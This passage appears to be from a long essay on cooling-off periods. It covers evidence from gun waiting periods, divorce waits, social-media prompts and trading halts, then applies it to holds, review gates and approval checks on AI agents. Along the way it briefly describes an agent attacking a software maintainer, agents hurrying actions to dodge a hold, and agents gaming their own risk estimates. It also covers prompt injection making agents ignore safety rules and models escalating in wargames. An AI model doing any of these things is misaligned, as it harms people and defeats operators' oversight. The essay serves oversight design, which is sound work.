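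Their reasons suggest that they did more than calm down. Ticket players and cash players reported similar levels of anger, yet the wait had a clearer effect on the ticket players. Nine of the eleven who changed their minds said something like "two lottery tickets are better than none". The day's wait seems to have let them think about what they would gain, even if they still felt cheated. Only one of the people who changed their minds had talked to anyone about the game, and that person said it had made no difference.

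Consumer law relies heavily on rights to undo a purchase. In the United States, a federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers, who can pressure buyers into deals they regret once the seller has left. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that have to offer rights like this and found that few of their customers use them. That may be because few customers have regrets, but the right is also usually explained in paperwork that hardly anyone reads, and customers have to send a notice to use it. The right may still help buyers who never use it, since a seller who knows that an angry customer can cancel may push less hard.

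The two kinds of rule also differ in what happens when a person does nothing. A gun buyer who never returns to the shop after a compulsory wait gets no gun, whereas a sale stands if the customer never sends a cancellation notice. The effort of taking that further step therefore makes a wait more effective and a right to cancel less effective.

### Handgun waiting periods

The laws with the best evidence are American ones that make people wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They estimated

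ln(r) = α + λ + βW + γB + δX + ε

for each state and year. Here r is the rate of gun deaths, α is a constant for each state, and λ is a constant for each year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period and B is 1 if it required background checks. X stands for other influences such as poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The state constants absorb lasting differences between, say, Texas and Vermont, and the year constants absorb changes that affected the whole country. So β measures whether gun deaths changed differently in states that adopted or dropped a waiting period. It came out at about −0.19 for gun homicides, a fall of 17%.

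States choose their own laws, so they might adopt a waiting period when homicides are about to fall anyway. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. Gun homicides again fell by 17%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so people don't seem to have switched to other weapons.

Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) disagree in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*. They studied laws from 1990 to 2013 in a similar way and found no significant effect on homicides. In their conference draft, they also found no effect on killings by spouses and partners, which a cooling-off period should be most likely to prevent. They cite an estimate that around 80% of offenders get their guns through informal or illegal channels, where no waiting period applies. They also found signs that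 states were less likely to adopt a delay after years with many homicides. If so, states did not adopt the laws at random, which is a problem for any comparison of this kind.

RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* notes that studies of gun policies usually have only 50 states to compare and that gun homicides are statistically rare, so the studies can easily miss a real effect. In 2020, RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce both total homicides and gun suicides as moderate.

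Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, studied a sudden rush to buy guns instead of relying on when states adopted delay laws. Demand jumped across the country in late 2012, after Barack Obama's re-election and the Sandy Hook school shooting, and stayed high for about six months. Google search data showed no evidence that interest in buying guns rose less in states with a delay, but relative to other states, handgun sales there were 14% lower and homicide rates were 3% lower. The gap in sales appeared even where the delay was short. A few days should hardly matter to someone who has thought about owning a gun for years, so the lost sales were probably impulse purchases.

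A fall in homicides under a delay law therefore doesn't necessarily show that buyers calmed down while they waited. Someone who gives up on buying a gun in January won't have one during an argument in March. The delay could save a life this way whether the buyer lost interest in owning a gun or found a second trip to the shop too much trouble. Koenig and Schindler's data can't separate these explanations. They do find that the extra killings in states without a delay mostly followed arguments, and that most of the extra female victims died at home. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the null result on partner killings.

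The Brady waiting period was also meant to give police time to check a buyer's background, so someone other than the buyer could stop the purchase. Luca and colleagues try to separate the effect of the wait from that of the checks by controlling for background checks, but in many states the two began together.

### What suicides add

The evidence on suicide is more consistent, and it bears more directly on whether an impulse passes. Edwards and colleagues found that purchase delays reduce gun suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides. Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a fall of about 5%, with the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. Luca and colleagues estimate a reduction of 6% to 11%, but the effect does not hold up once they allow each state its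 own trend. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) report the highest overall figure, 12%, in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*.

The share of gun suicides that involve a recently obtained gun gives a rough check on these numbers. Edwards and colleagues cite a study in Tennessee and Washington in which about 5% of people who died by gun suicide had obtained the gun within the previous two weeks. In a smaller New Hampshire study, at least 8% had bought or rented it within a week. If those shares are typical, a wait that prevented every one of these deaths would reduce gun suicides by 5% to 8%. Cooling off alone could therefore explain a fall of 2% to 5%, but a fall of 12% would need another cause as well, such as fewer households owning a gun. Lower gun ownership could plausibly contribute, since RAND (2026) reports that gun ownership is associated with 60% of the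 variation in suicide rates between states.

Hadah and colleagues also report falls of 37% among white people and 40% among people over 55. These subgroup figures deserve less weight, because white people account for most gun suicides in the United States and a 37% fall among them is hard to reconcile with a 12% fall overall.

### Waiting for a divorce

Since 2008, South Korea has made couples who agree to divorce wait one month, or three if they have children. A court can shorten the wait in cases of violence. In 2021, China introduced a 30-day wait for couples who register a divorce without going to court. Either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. The couple stays married unless both spouses return within the next 30 days to collect the certificate.

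Registered divorces in China fell sharply in 2021, but the drop is very weak evidence that tempers cooled. Some couples had hurried to divorce before the cooling-off rule began, which left fewer to divorce the following year. Of the rest, some may have made up, given in to their parents, or missed the second appointment. The rule also lets one spouse block the divorce, which isn't cooling off if the other still wants to leave.

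Critics say that cooling-off periods for divorce trap people in danger. In China, a violent husband can withdraw the application during the 30-day wait, and he has at least a month to frighten his wife into withdrawing it herself. She can sue for divorce without the wait, but Chinese courts often refuse a first petition. Korea's exception for violence helps only people who can tell a court about it. A wait to divorce can be more dangerous than a wait to buy a handgun, because someone without a handgun is usually safe while they wait, and someone trying to leave an abusive marriage often isn't.

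### Ten seconds before a post

Email programs offer much shorter waits. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds each message for between 5 and 30 seconds, and Outlook users can set a rule that holds messages for up to two hours. Despite its name, Gmail's feature delays sending, so the recipient gets nothing until the hold ends. But it shares the weakness of a right to undo, because the message goes out unless the sender stops it.

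In the summer of 2012, Wang, Leon and colleagues tried something similar with 21 Facebook users for about three weeks (*Privacy Nudges for Social Media*). For seven of them, clicking "Post" started a ten-second countdown, during which they could cancel the post, edit it, or skip the wait with a "Post now" button. Eight others got the countdown and an assessment of the post's tone, such as a warning that other people might see it as negative. The remaining six had no wait but saw pictures of people who would be able to read the post.

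Wang and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the groups were so small, but they list how much each person posted. Dividing by the number of days gives these averages:

| What people saw | Posts per person per day before | Posts per person per day during |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Countdown and verdict on tone | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Pictures of the audience, no wait | 2.9 | 3.1 |

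Posting fell in both groups with a countdown and not in the group without one, but the countdown may not have caused the fall, because a technical fault temporarily stopped posts from appearing in only those two groups. One man accounts for much of the fall in the timer group. He went from 114 posts in 13 days to 17 in 16 days. He said the timer had made him realise that many of his posts were unnecessary, but he also complained that the application "was eating my posts".

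The individual edits are more convincing. The same man typed "God damn. That's so cool man" and changed it to "Wow." Another said he had used the pause to make a venting post more acceptable in public. Others mostly fixed typos. Rereading gave these people a little new information, because they noticed things in their own messages. Some users found the delay annoying, and some began to ignore the features after a few days. One man who was warned about his tone wrote a post complaining about the warning and swearing at it.

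A second trial, which combined the countdown with the audience reminder, ran for six weeks with 28 people. Cranor, who worked on both trials, says in *Conducting Usable Security Studies* that the sample was still too small to measure changes in behaviour well. Counting cancelled posts wouldn't show whether the countdown worked, because people also cancel posts without one. Das and Kramer found in *Self-Censorship on Facebook* that 71% of 3.9 million users wrote something and then held it back at least once in 17 days. A proper trial would assign the countdown at random to many thousands of people and compare how often users with and without it delete or regret posts. Platforms have run large trials since, but the best known tested prompts to reconsider a message's wording, without making anyone wait.

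Cranor's work on security warnings gives a better idea of how people respond to repeated delays. In an experiment in which 2,227 people saw a request to install software, a forced delay reduced installations from a suspicious publisher, as did making people type the publisher's name or move the mouse across it. After many repetitions, a delay combined with an animation became less effective, while typing and moving the mouse did not. Typing a name requires people to look at it, whereas they can think about something else during a delay.

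### How long a wait has to be

Suppose Tom's anger halves every twenty minutes. The figure is invented, but other figures would give a similar pattern. After ten seconds, 99% of his anger remains, after ten minutes 71%, and after an hour 13%. By the next morning practically none is left, and waiting another week would make no difference to it.

This fits the evidence fairly well. Ten seconds is far too short for much anger to fade, and the Facebook users mostly described rereading their posts. Ten minutes was enough to change many decisions in Maastricht. Edwards and colleagues found that waits of a week or longer to buy a gun prevented no more suicides than shorter waits, but this comparison is weak because few states changed the length. The shortest wait they studied was 48 hours. They also cite a study in which 70% of survivors of nearly fatal suicide attempts had deliberated for less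 than an hour, so even a 48-hour wait would outlast many suicidal crises.

The calculation assumes that nothing stirs the anger up again. If Tom rereads Dana's email every hour, he may be as angry on Friday as he was on Monday. The Maastricht questionnaire may have helped partly by keeping people from going back over what had angered them.

Fading has the best support of the four mechanisms, from the ultimatum game and the suicide studies together. There is also fair evidence that having to come back, or to do something tedious, deters people, though in the gun data this effect is hard to separate from fading desire. The evidence for new information and for other people stepping in is much weaker, mostly because the experiments excluded both to isolate cooling off. Both may therefore matter a great deal in ordinary quarrels.

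How long the delay needs to be also depends on whether Tom needs time to calm down or Dana needs time to send him news. If she needs an hour to find the right spreadsheet, a ten-minute hold on Tom's reply will end before she can send it, even if ten minutes is long enough for him to calm down.

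## Delay for AI agents: when waiting changes anything

Suppose Tom's agent has drafted an angry reply to Dana and the harness holds it for an hour. A wait could have helped Tom in four ways, but two of them don't apply to his agent, because it has no anger that fades with time and doesn't find returning to a task tedious. The other two can still work, because Dana might send the right spreadsheet, or Tom might see the draft and stop it.

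### The same context an hour later

Anything that works like anger in a language model has to be in the text it reads. If that text is the same an hour later, the model faces the same choice. Models choose their words partly at random, so the model may still write a different reply, as many did when Jensen and colleagues repeated their questions. But the second reply is as likely to be harsher as milder, and the harness could have requested it without the delay.

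Richardson's equations give the same result for a whole quarrel. Halving every constant halves both rates of change, so hostility follows the same path at half the speed. In the runaway example (k = l = 0.5, a = b = 0.4, g = h = 1), hostility reaches 1,474 at time 50. With every constant halved, it is 112 at time 50 and reaches 1,474 at time 100. The quarrel still escalates without limit because ab − kl, which changes from −0.09 to −0.0225, remains negative.

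Slowing a quarrel gives people more time to notice it, but this helps only if someone is watching. The matplotlib agent's operator left it running for six days after the attack.

A hold can also do harm. If the model writes a reply at 10:00 and the harness releases it at 11:00, the reply may not take into account an apology that arrived at 10:20. Faria and Martynyuk found that this kind of lag can destabilise a stable pair. At the end of the hold, the harness should instead discard the old draft, add any new messages to the context, and have the model write again.

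Statements about time in a model's context may matter more than how much time actually passes. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 escalated further when there was a deadline, although the deadline was only a statement of how many turns remained. A harness could tell a model that a day had passed without actually waiting, and the model might write a calmer reply because people do after a day's wait.

The harness can also remove text from an agent's context. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back the context by cutting it short, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the world. Replacing Dana's insult with a neutral summary takes seconds, and is probably the closest an agent can get to what two hours in a meeting does for a person.

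### Thinking is not the same as waiting

People often use a wait to think, but waiting and reasoning are separate for a model, which can reason for five seconds or sit idle for a week. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured how much reasoning improves a model's decisions. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept, reject or keep working on 1,200 simulated laboratory samples, and compared each decision with the best one available. The average loss was 0.268 when the model answered directly and 0.057 when it reasoned first, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1. Raising the reasoning above its lowest setting brought no detectable further gain. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already did well without reasoning (an average loss of 0.062), did not clearly improve with it.

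So delay corrects mistakes only if the model computes during it, though a few seconds of computation can correct many. But these mistakes were misjudgements about samples, not hostile acts. In the games in *The Memory Curse*, reasoning often made models less cooperative.

Reasoning takes time, and a deadline can cut it off. Barazandeh and colleagues replayed recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions with a limit of 2.1 seconds, after which the system automatically rejected the sample. On average, answers that arrived in time were worth about 0.05 more than a rejection, while the late ones would have been worth about 0.25 more. The model tended to be slowest when its answer mattered most, so the deadline discarded its more valuable answers.

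### Five seconds in May 2010

Exchanges have been pausing trading programs for years, though these programs don't calm down either. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. It was set to make up 9% of the contracts traded, whatever the price. At 2:45:28 p.m., after the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, the exchange's software stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds.

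CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. But the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group says the program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

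The pause had no effect on the program that many people blamed for the crash, but it gave everyone else time to place orders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-speed traders who were most active in the contracts didn't change their pattern of trading as prices fell, either.

One recovery is weak evidence that pauses work, especially since this pause began at the day's lowest price, so every later price that day had to be the same or higher. Comparing the futures with the shares themselves gives slightly better evidence, because the shares had no such pause and reached their low later. CME Group pointed this out, though it had an interest in crediting its own safeguard. The market also remained fragile. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, reports that far fewer orders were waiting on the exchange after the pause than before it.

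Five seconds was enough because other traders, many of them using software, were watching and could respond. A five-second hold on Tom's agent would be useless if Tom were the only one checking the message, but it might be long enough if another program were checking it.

### Rushing to get in before the pause

Traders who know that a halt is coming may hurry to sell before it, which market participants call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which investors sell early to avoid being stuck with shares during a halt, and this selling makes the halt more likely. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they then looked at S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and trading volume both rose as the market approached the level that would trigger a halt. That fits their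 model, but falling markets tend to be volatile anyway.

In January 2016, China introduced a trading halt for any 5% fall in the market. Falls triggered it on two of the first four trading days, and the government then abolished it.

Other studies find the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices neared the trigger. WFE, an industry body for exchanges, found that traders also held back just before the four American halts of March 2020.

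The length of the halt might explain some of this disagreement. The European interruptions were brief, while China's rule closed the market for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* compared temporary halts, full closures and uninterrupted trading in nine laboratory markets, and found that closures made people trade earlier. Traders have much more reason to hurry when they will be shut out for the day than for two minutes.

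An agent could respond to a hold in the same way. If its harness starts holding messages after the third hostile one in an hour, an agent that knows this could fit everything into the first two. An operator can avoid this by holding every action of a given kind, such as every public post, so the agent gains nothing by hurrying.

### Letting other people find the fault

Agents that write software regularly install packages, code published by other people. Sometimes an attacker takes over a publisher's account and releases a harmful version. This happened in September 2025 to chalk and debug, two very popular JavaScript packages. Other developers spotted the malicious code, and the harmful versions were gone within hours.

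Some package managers can now refuse any version younger than an age the user chooses. One of them, pnpm, added this setting in the same month as the attack. A one-day wait would have kept out the harmful versions of chalk.

The package and the agent stay the same during that day, but security companies scan the code, other users run into trouble, and the publisher may notice the break-in. This is one of the clearest cases in which waiting can help a machine, but it only helps if somebody examines the package in the meantime. If everyone waited a week and nobody scanned new releases, people would discover the attack a week later.

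Some attacks stay hidden longer than any practical wait. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in xz, a widely used compression tool, and an engineer found it about five weeks later. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so operators need a way to exempt them.

### Pauses that end when something has changed

A timed delay ends whether or not anything has happened. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), which classifies the behaviour of data-analysis software, lists two alternatives: a delay that depends on a measurement, and one that lasts until another party acknowledges the action. These suit agents better because they tie the end of the wait to what makes waiting useful.

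*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) develops this idea into "informed abstention." Its software blocks an agent's next action if any of three conditions holds, and reports what is missing.

- The request lacks a detail. If a user says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company employs two Sarahs, the agent has to ask which one.
- The agent can't confirm the state of things. After restarting a server, it must check that the server is running before it reports success. The software checks up to five times, half a second apart.
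- Nobody has authorised the action. A separate model reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and decides whether the user has explicitly approved it.

They tested this on seven models, using 120 simulated requests that an agent should not carry out as given and 24 that it should. Each model ran with no policy, with written instructions to be careful, and with the checks in the harness. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of unsafe requests blocked and the second is the share of safe requests completed.

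| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Checks in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe requests and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checks did much better on both measures, and they blocked 87.5% to 91% of the unsafe requests across all seven models.

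The comparison favors the checks, however. The "no policy" prompt included the instruction "Do not delay", so it was not neutral. The prompt used with the checks also included an instruction not to ask again once the user had agreed, which the instructions-only prompt lacked. That extra sentence may account for some of GPT-4o's recovery from 4% to 92%.

Models need some outside help to know when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine and the other had a single flaw that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 were below 50%. Acting at random would get at most 25%. Some agents noticed the flaw only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled it and then told the user they had found no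 suitable replacement, at which point waiting longer would not have helped.

A rule about the order of actions would have prevented this without any waiting. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language for writing such rules, with terms like "before" and "after". It also describes software that can detect a violation before the action runs. An airline could require an agent to find a replacement seat before it cancels the old one.

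A more flexible method is to have the model itself consult a set of rules before each important action. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) tried this on agents that order stock for supermarkets. The agent reads the rules that apply, reasons about them, and then proceeds, changes its plan or refers the decision to a manager. It decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, and the check added 0.65 seconds on average. For instance, when it was about to place a $45,000 order, it usually recognised that anything above $10,000 needed a manager's approval.

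Bandara and colleagues compare this to an employee who thinks before acting, but they concede that the model works through the rules afresh each time and never absorbs them. Both errors are worrying because the agent found the right rules, recognised the conflict, and still reasoned its way to the wrong answer, much as some of Payne's players did. One error involved the $45,000 order. A spending limit is better placed in the harness, where the model's reasoning can't override it. The 95% figure is also rough, since it comes from only four scenarios, each repeated ten times.

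### Holding what can't be undone

Holding every action would make an agent very slow. The obvious actions to exempt are those the agent can reverse. *Parallax* (2026) describes software that saves a copy of a file or database before the agent changes it. For irreversible actions outside the system, such as sending an email, the paper recommends human approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

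*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read information to R4 for those that nobody can take back. Sending something to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it later, because people may already have read it. The paper's software leaves R0 and R1 actions to the agent's ordinary permissions and asks for approval for R2 to R4. It doesn't impose timed waits, but an operator could set a delay for each class, such as zero for R1, ten minutes for R2 and a day for R4.

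In a replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs, the software would have stopped to ask about the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action. A simpler rule, which asked about any action other than reading, caught 18. The 11 extra catches all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, almost the same as the simpler rule. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions when asked.

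It is hard to decide which actions count as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the rest were higher. Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. If Dana has edited the report since Tom's agent changed it, restoring the old version deletes her edits.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row before a person has to step in. Regulators would raise the limit only after shorter sequences had proved very safe. He has not tested this, and he is concerned with catastrophes rather than office disputes. But counting actions instead of time makes sense for software that can do in ten minutes what takes a person a week.

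### Whether a hold is worth its cost

An operator can decide whether to hold an action by comparing what the wait is likely to save with what it costs. Hold the action if

q × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, L is the loss if it is, q is the chance that somebody or something catches the mistake during the wait, and c is the cost of waiting.

Suppose Tom's agent is about to pay a supplier. There is a 2% chance that the payment is wrong, a wrong payment would lose $50,000, and waiting an hour would catch half of all mistakes. Waiting saves 0.5 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $500 on average, so if it costs $100, the harness should hold the payment. If a wrong payment would lose only $200, waiting saves $2 on average and the agent should go ahead. At a cost of $100, waiting is worthwhile only if a wrong payment would lose more than $10,000.

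The same reasoning shows how long to wait. Suppose each further hour costs $100 and allows half of the remaining mistakes to be caught.

| Hour | Expected loss avoided in that hour | Cost of that hour | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $100 | $400 |
| 2 | $250 | $100 | $550 |
| 3 | $125 | $100 | $575 |
| 4 | $62.50 | $100 | $537.50 |

Three hours is the best choice here. But mistakes are rarely discovered at such a steady rate. If Tom is asleep and no other check is running, q stays at zero until he wakes up, so holding the action for an hour at midnight only costs money. More generally, q is zero when a model is left alone with an unchanged context, so under the rule no wait is worthwhile.

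The numbers are hard to get. None of the tests above measured q, which would require watching what people do with the time. An agent shouldn't estimate p and L for itself, because it could avoid every hold by predicting that nothing will go wrong, just as Arkin and Ulam's robot could avoid guilt by forecasting high damage. Operators can instead set rough values for each kind of action and correct them as mistakes turn up. Even values wrong by a factor of three would separate the $50,000 payment from the $200 one.

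### Emergencies, rivals and false urgency

Waiting can do harm. Some chemical reactions must be stopped within 35 seconds, and a fire warning is of little use after an hour. Under the rule, c is very large in an emergency, so the agent should act. The difficulty is recognising an emergency. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines an assistant that receives a burst of messages about a child's school. The messages can wait if they concern a school event but not if the child has been injured, and a harness that sorted them by sender would delay them in both cases.

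Operators can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which emergency actions an agent can take without waiting, and choosing ones that are easy to reverse. An agent that suspects a break-in could suspend an account immediately but delay any decision to delete it. Operators also have to choose what happens if time runs out, and doing nothing isn't always right. The safe default for an angry email is not to send it, but for a chemical reaction it is to stop the reaction.

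In some settings, an agent that waits can lose to a faster rival. If two agents are bidding for the last hotel room, the one that waits an hour will lose it. An exchange avoids this by stopping everyone at once, so that nobody loses their place, and a shared marketplace for agents could do the same. An operator acting alone has to count the lost room as part of c. In most quarrels there is no advantage in replying first, and Dana gains very little by sending her insult at 10:01 instead of 11:01.

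The hardest objection to answer is that people will fake emergencies. If a harness lets urgent messages skip the wait, fraudsters will mark their messages urgent, as they already do when they write to people. A short deadline also cuts off the reasoning that might have exposed the fraud. Letting the model decide whether to wait is risky. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that claims of authority and instructions hidden in web pages or tool results can make agents ignore the safety rules in their prompts.

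Suppose a message tells Tom's agent to pay $50,000 to a new bank account immediately, and adds that an hour's delay will cost $5,000. An urgent request to use a new account is itself a sign of fraud, so p should rise above 2%. If 30% of such messages are fraudulent, waiting saves 0.5 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $7,500 on average. The delay costs $5,000 only if the request is genuine, so its average cost is 0.7 × $5,000 = $3,500, and the harness should hold the payment. With these figures, it should do so whenever the chance of fraud is above one in six. If the agent believed the message and left p at 2%, it would calculate that waiting saves $500 and costs about $5,000, and would pay.

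The harness can also look for evidence of urgency that the sender doesn't control, such as a fire alarm, a due date in a signed contract or a reading from the company's own monitoring system. Without such evidence, a claim of urgency should alert Tom sooner but not shorten the wait. The request then gets a person's attention within minutes, which helps a supplier with a real emergency but not a fraudster, who wants to avoid that attention.

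## Review before sending: prompts to people and checks on agents' drafts

In draft-then-review, someone writes out an action, and they or somebody else checks it before it takes effect. This may involve a wait, but a program can check a draft in under a second, and leaving a draft unread for a week doesn't count as review. The reviewer must be able to reach a different judgement from the first, so it matters a lot who reviews the draft and what they can see.

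The rule for deciding whether to hold an action used q, the chance that a person or a system catches a mistake in time. Researchers have measured something close to q for several kinds of reviewer and found that it is sometimes very low.

### Asking people to reconsider

Social platforms have run the largest trials of review, using on-screen messages called friction prompts that ask people to reconsider before posting or sharing. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested one on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks. A program scored each reply in English when its author clicked to send it. If the reply looked offensive enough, half the users saw their text again, with buttons to send, edit or delete it, and the other half saw no prompt. In a sample from before the trial, human raters judged 95% of the flagged replies toxic by majority vote.

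| What users did with a flagged reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Sent it unchanged | 69% |
| Cancelled it | 9% |
| Edited it to be less offensive | 8% |
| Edited it without making it less offensive | 14% |

The last group includes people who replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks, people who changed nothing of substance, and a few who made the reply worse. The split between the two kinds of edit is based on a sample of only 100.

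Users who got the prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who didn't (5.80 each against 6.20), and about as many replies in total. Most offensive replies never triggered a prompt, partly because nobody could get more than two a day, so the fall is smaller than the table might suggest. Per person, cancelling accounts for about 0.17 fewer offensive replies and editing for about 0.14. Users who got prompts also wrote about 0.12 fewer replies that qualified for a prompt. These rough figures add up to 0.43, close to the measured fall of 0.40, so more than a quarter of the effect came from replies that people never drafted.

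The prompts' effect may fade less than the cancellation rates suggest. Users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and fewer at each later one, possibly because they learned to click through. But 4.3% fewer of the prompted users wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. After the first prompt, some people may have stopped writing the replies they would have cancelled, leaving mostly the ones they meant. Even users who went on to write five or more qualifying replies cancelled 11% of their first ones.

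Katsaros and colleagues also expected people to delete fewer posts afterwards, because they would have fewer to regret, but found no change. Their test could hardly have detected one, because users deleted about 18 posts each and the margin of error on that figure was larger than the number of offensive replies the prompts prevented.

The prompts also had a very small calming effect on the other people in these arguments. Among replies to the flagged posts, 2.9% were offensive if the post's author had seen a prompt, compared with 3.1% if not.

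The trial didn't include a neutral message, such as "Send this reply?", so it can't separate the effect of pausing from the effect of learning that a program had flagged the reply. All three researchers worked at Twitter, which paid for the study.

In 2020, Twitter introduced another prompt, which asked people about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company said that people then opened articles more often. This kind of review can bring in new information, but opening more articles doesn't mean that people read them or shared better ones.

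Reddit's Post Guidance is stricter. Each community's volunteer moderators write rules, and software applies them while someone is drafting a post. In one community, the software rejects titles that don't end in a question mark. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, randomly gave the feature to about half of 97,616 people in 33 communities. People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts but had 5.8% more posts still up after 72 hours. The share of submissions that stayed up was thus about a fifth higher (1.058/0.87 = 1.22).

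Automated moderation software removed 35% fewer posts, while the number that human moderators removed didn't change significantly. So the feature mostly caught what a simple program can catch. It had no significant effect on how active people were afterwards, which suggests that few left in annoyance.

Post Guidance probably did better than Twitter's prompt because it identifies the specific fault, and people can't always click past it. The fault is also easy to fix. Adding a question mark doesn't change what someone wanted to ask, but removing an insult to Dana would defeat the purpose of the message. Post Guidance's rules match patterns of text, so they can't enforce a rule like "be kind".

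### A draft with four faults

A language model can at least try to judge whether a draft is kind. Suppose Dana writes on the company's public forum that the figures in Tom's report are wrong. Tom's agent, which was told to defend the report, drafts this reply: "Dana has made errors in four reports this year. She told me in June that she can't keep up with her work. Readers can decide whom to trust."

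The draft has four faults:

- It insults a colleague in public.
- It repeats something Dana wrote in a private email.
- One of the four errors was Tom's, because he had sent her the wrong spreadsheet. His mailbox shows this.
- Tom and Dana agreed over lunch that she would correct her post herself. Neither of them wrote this down.

The agent's harness could send the draft to the model that wrote it, to another model, or to a person.

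### The same model looks again

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, by Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, provides the best-known evidence that a model can restrain itself this way. They reused Rivera and colleagues' wargame, in which one model plays eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chooses from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran each version of the game ten times.

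| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Write private thoughts on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Much less randomness in the choice of words | 3.33 | 48% |

The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear attacks, of which there had been about six across the ten original runs.

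That is a large effect for a sentence or two of instructions, but the prompt both made the model write before acting and told it what to write about. The model may simply treat the phrase "de-escalation strategies" as an order. The planning prompt doesn't settle the matter, because it also hints at the preferred answer by mentioning "unintended and undesired adversary responses" as something to reduce. A better test would include a prompt to reflect that doesn't hint at the preferred answer, and an order to de-escalate without reflection.

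Reducing the randomness worked nearly as well as the de-escalation prompt and involved no extra reflection, so some of the original escalation probably came from the model occasionally picking unlikely words. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a model that gave in to everyone would have scored very well. The model reflected before it chose and never looked back at a draft, so this wasn't strictly a review.

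Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models. Payne's three models reflected in writing before every move and still escalated heavily, but he ran no games without the reflection. Jensen and colleagues tested eight newer models without a review step. In a wargame described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, models kept finding ways out of a crisis until the designers gave one side the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. That change was enough to lead to the use of nuclear weapons. An instruction to win an argument might likewise outweigh an instruction to reflect on it.

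There is better evidence on how newer models review their own past actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate actions such as code changes and the forwarding of confidential documents. Sometimes the action was in the model's own part of the conversation, and sometimes the researchers put the same action into a new conversation as something a user had supplied.

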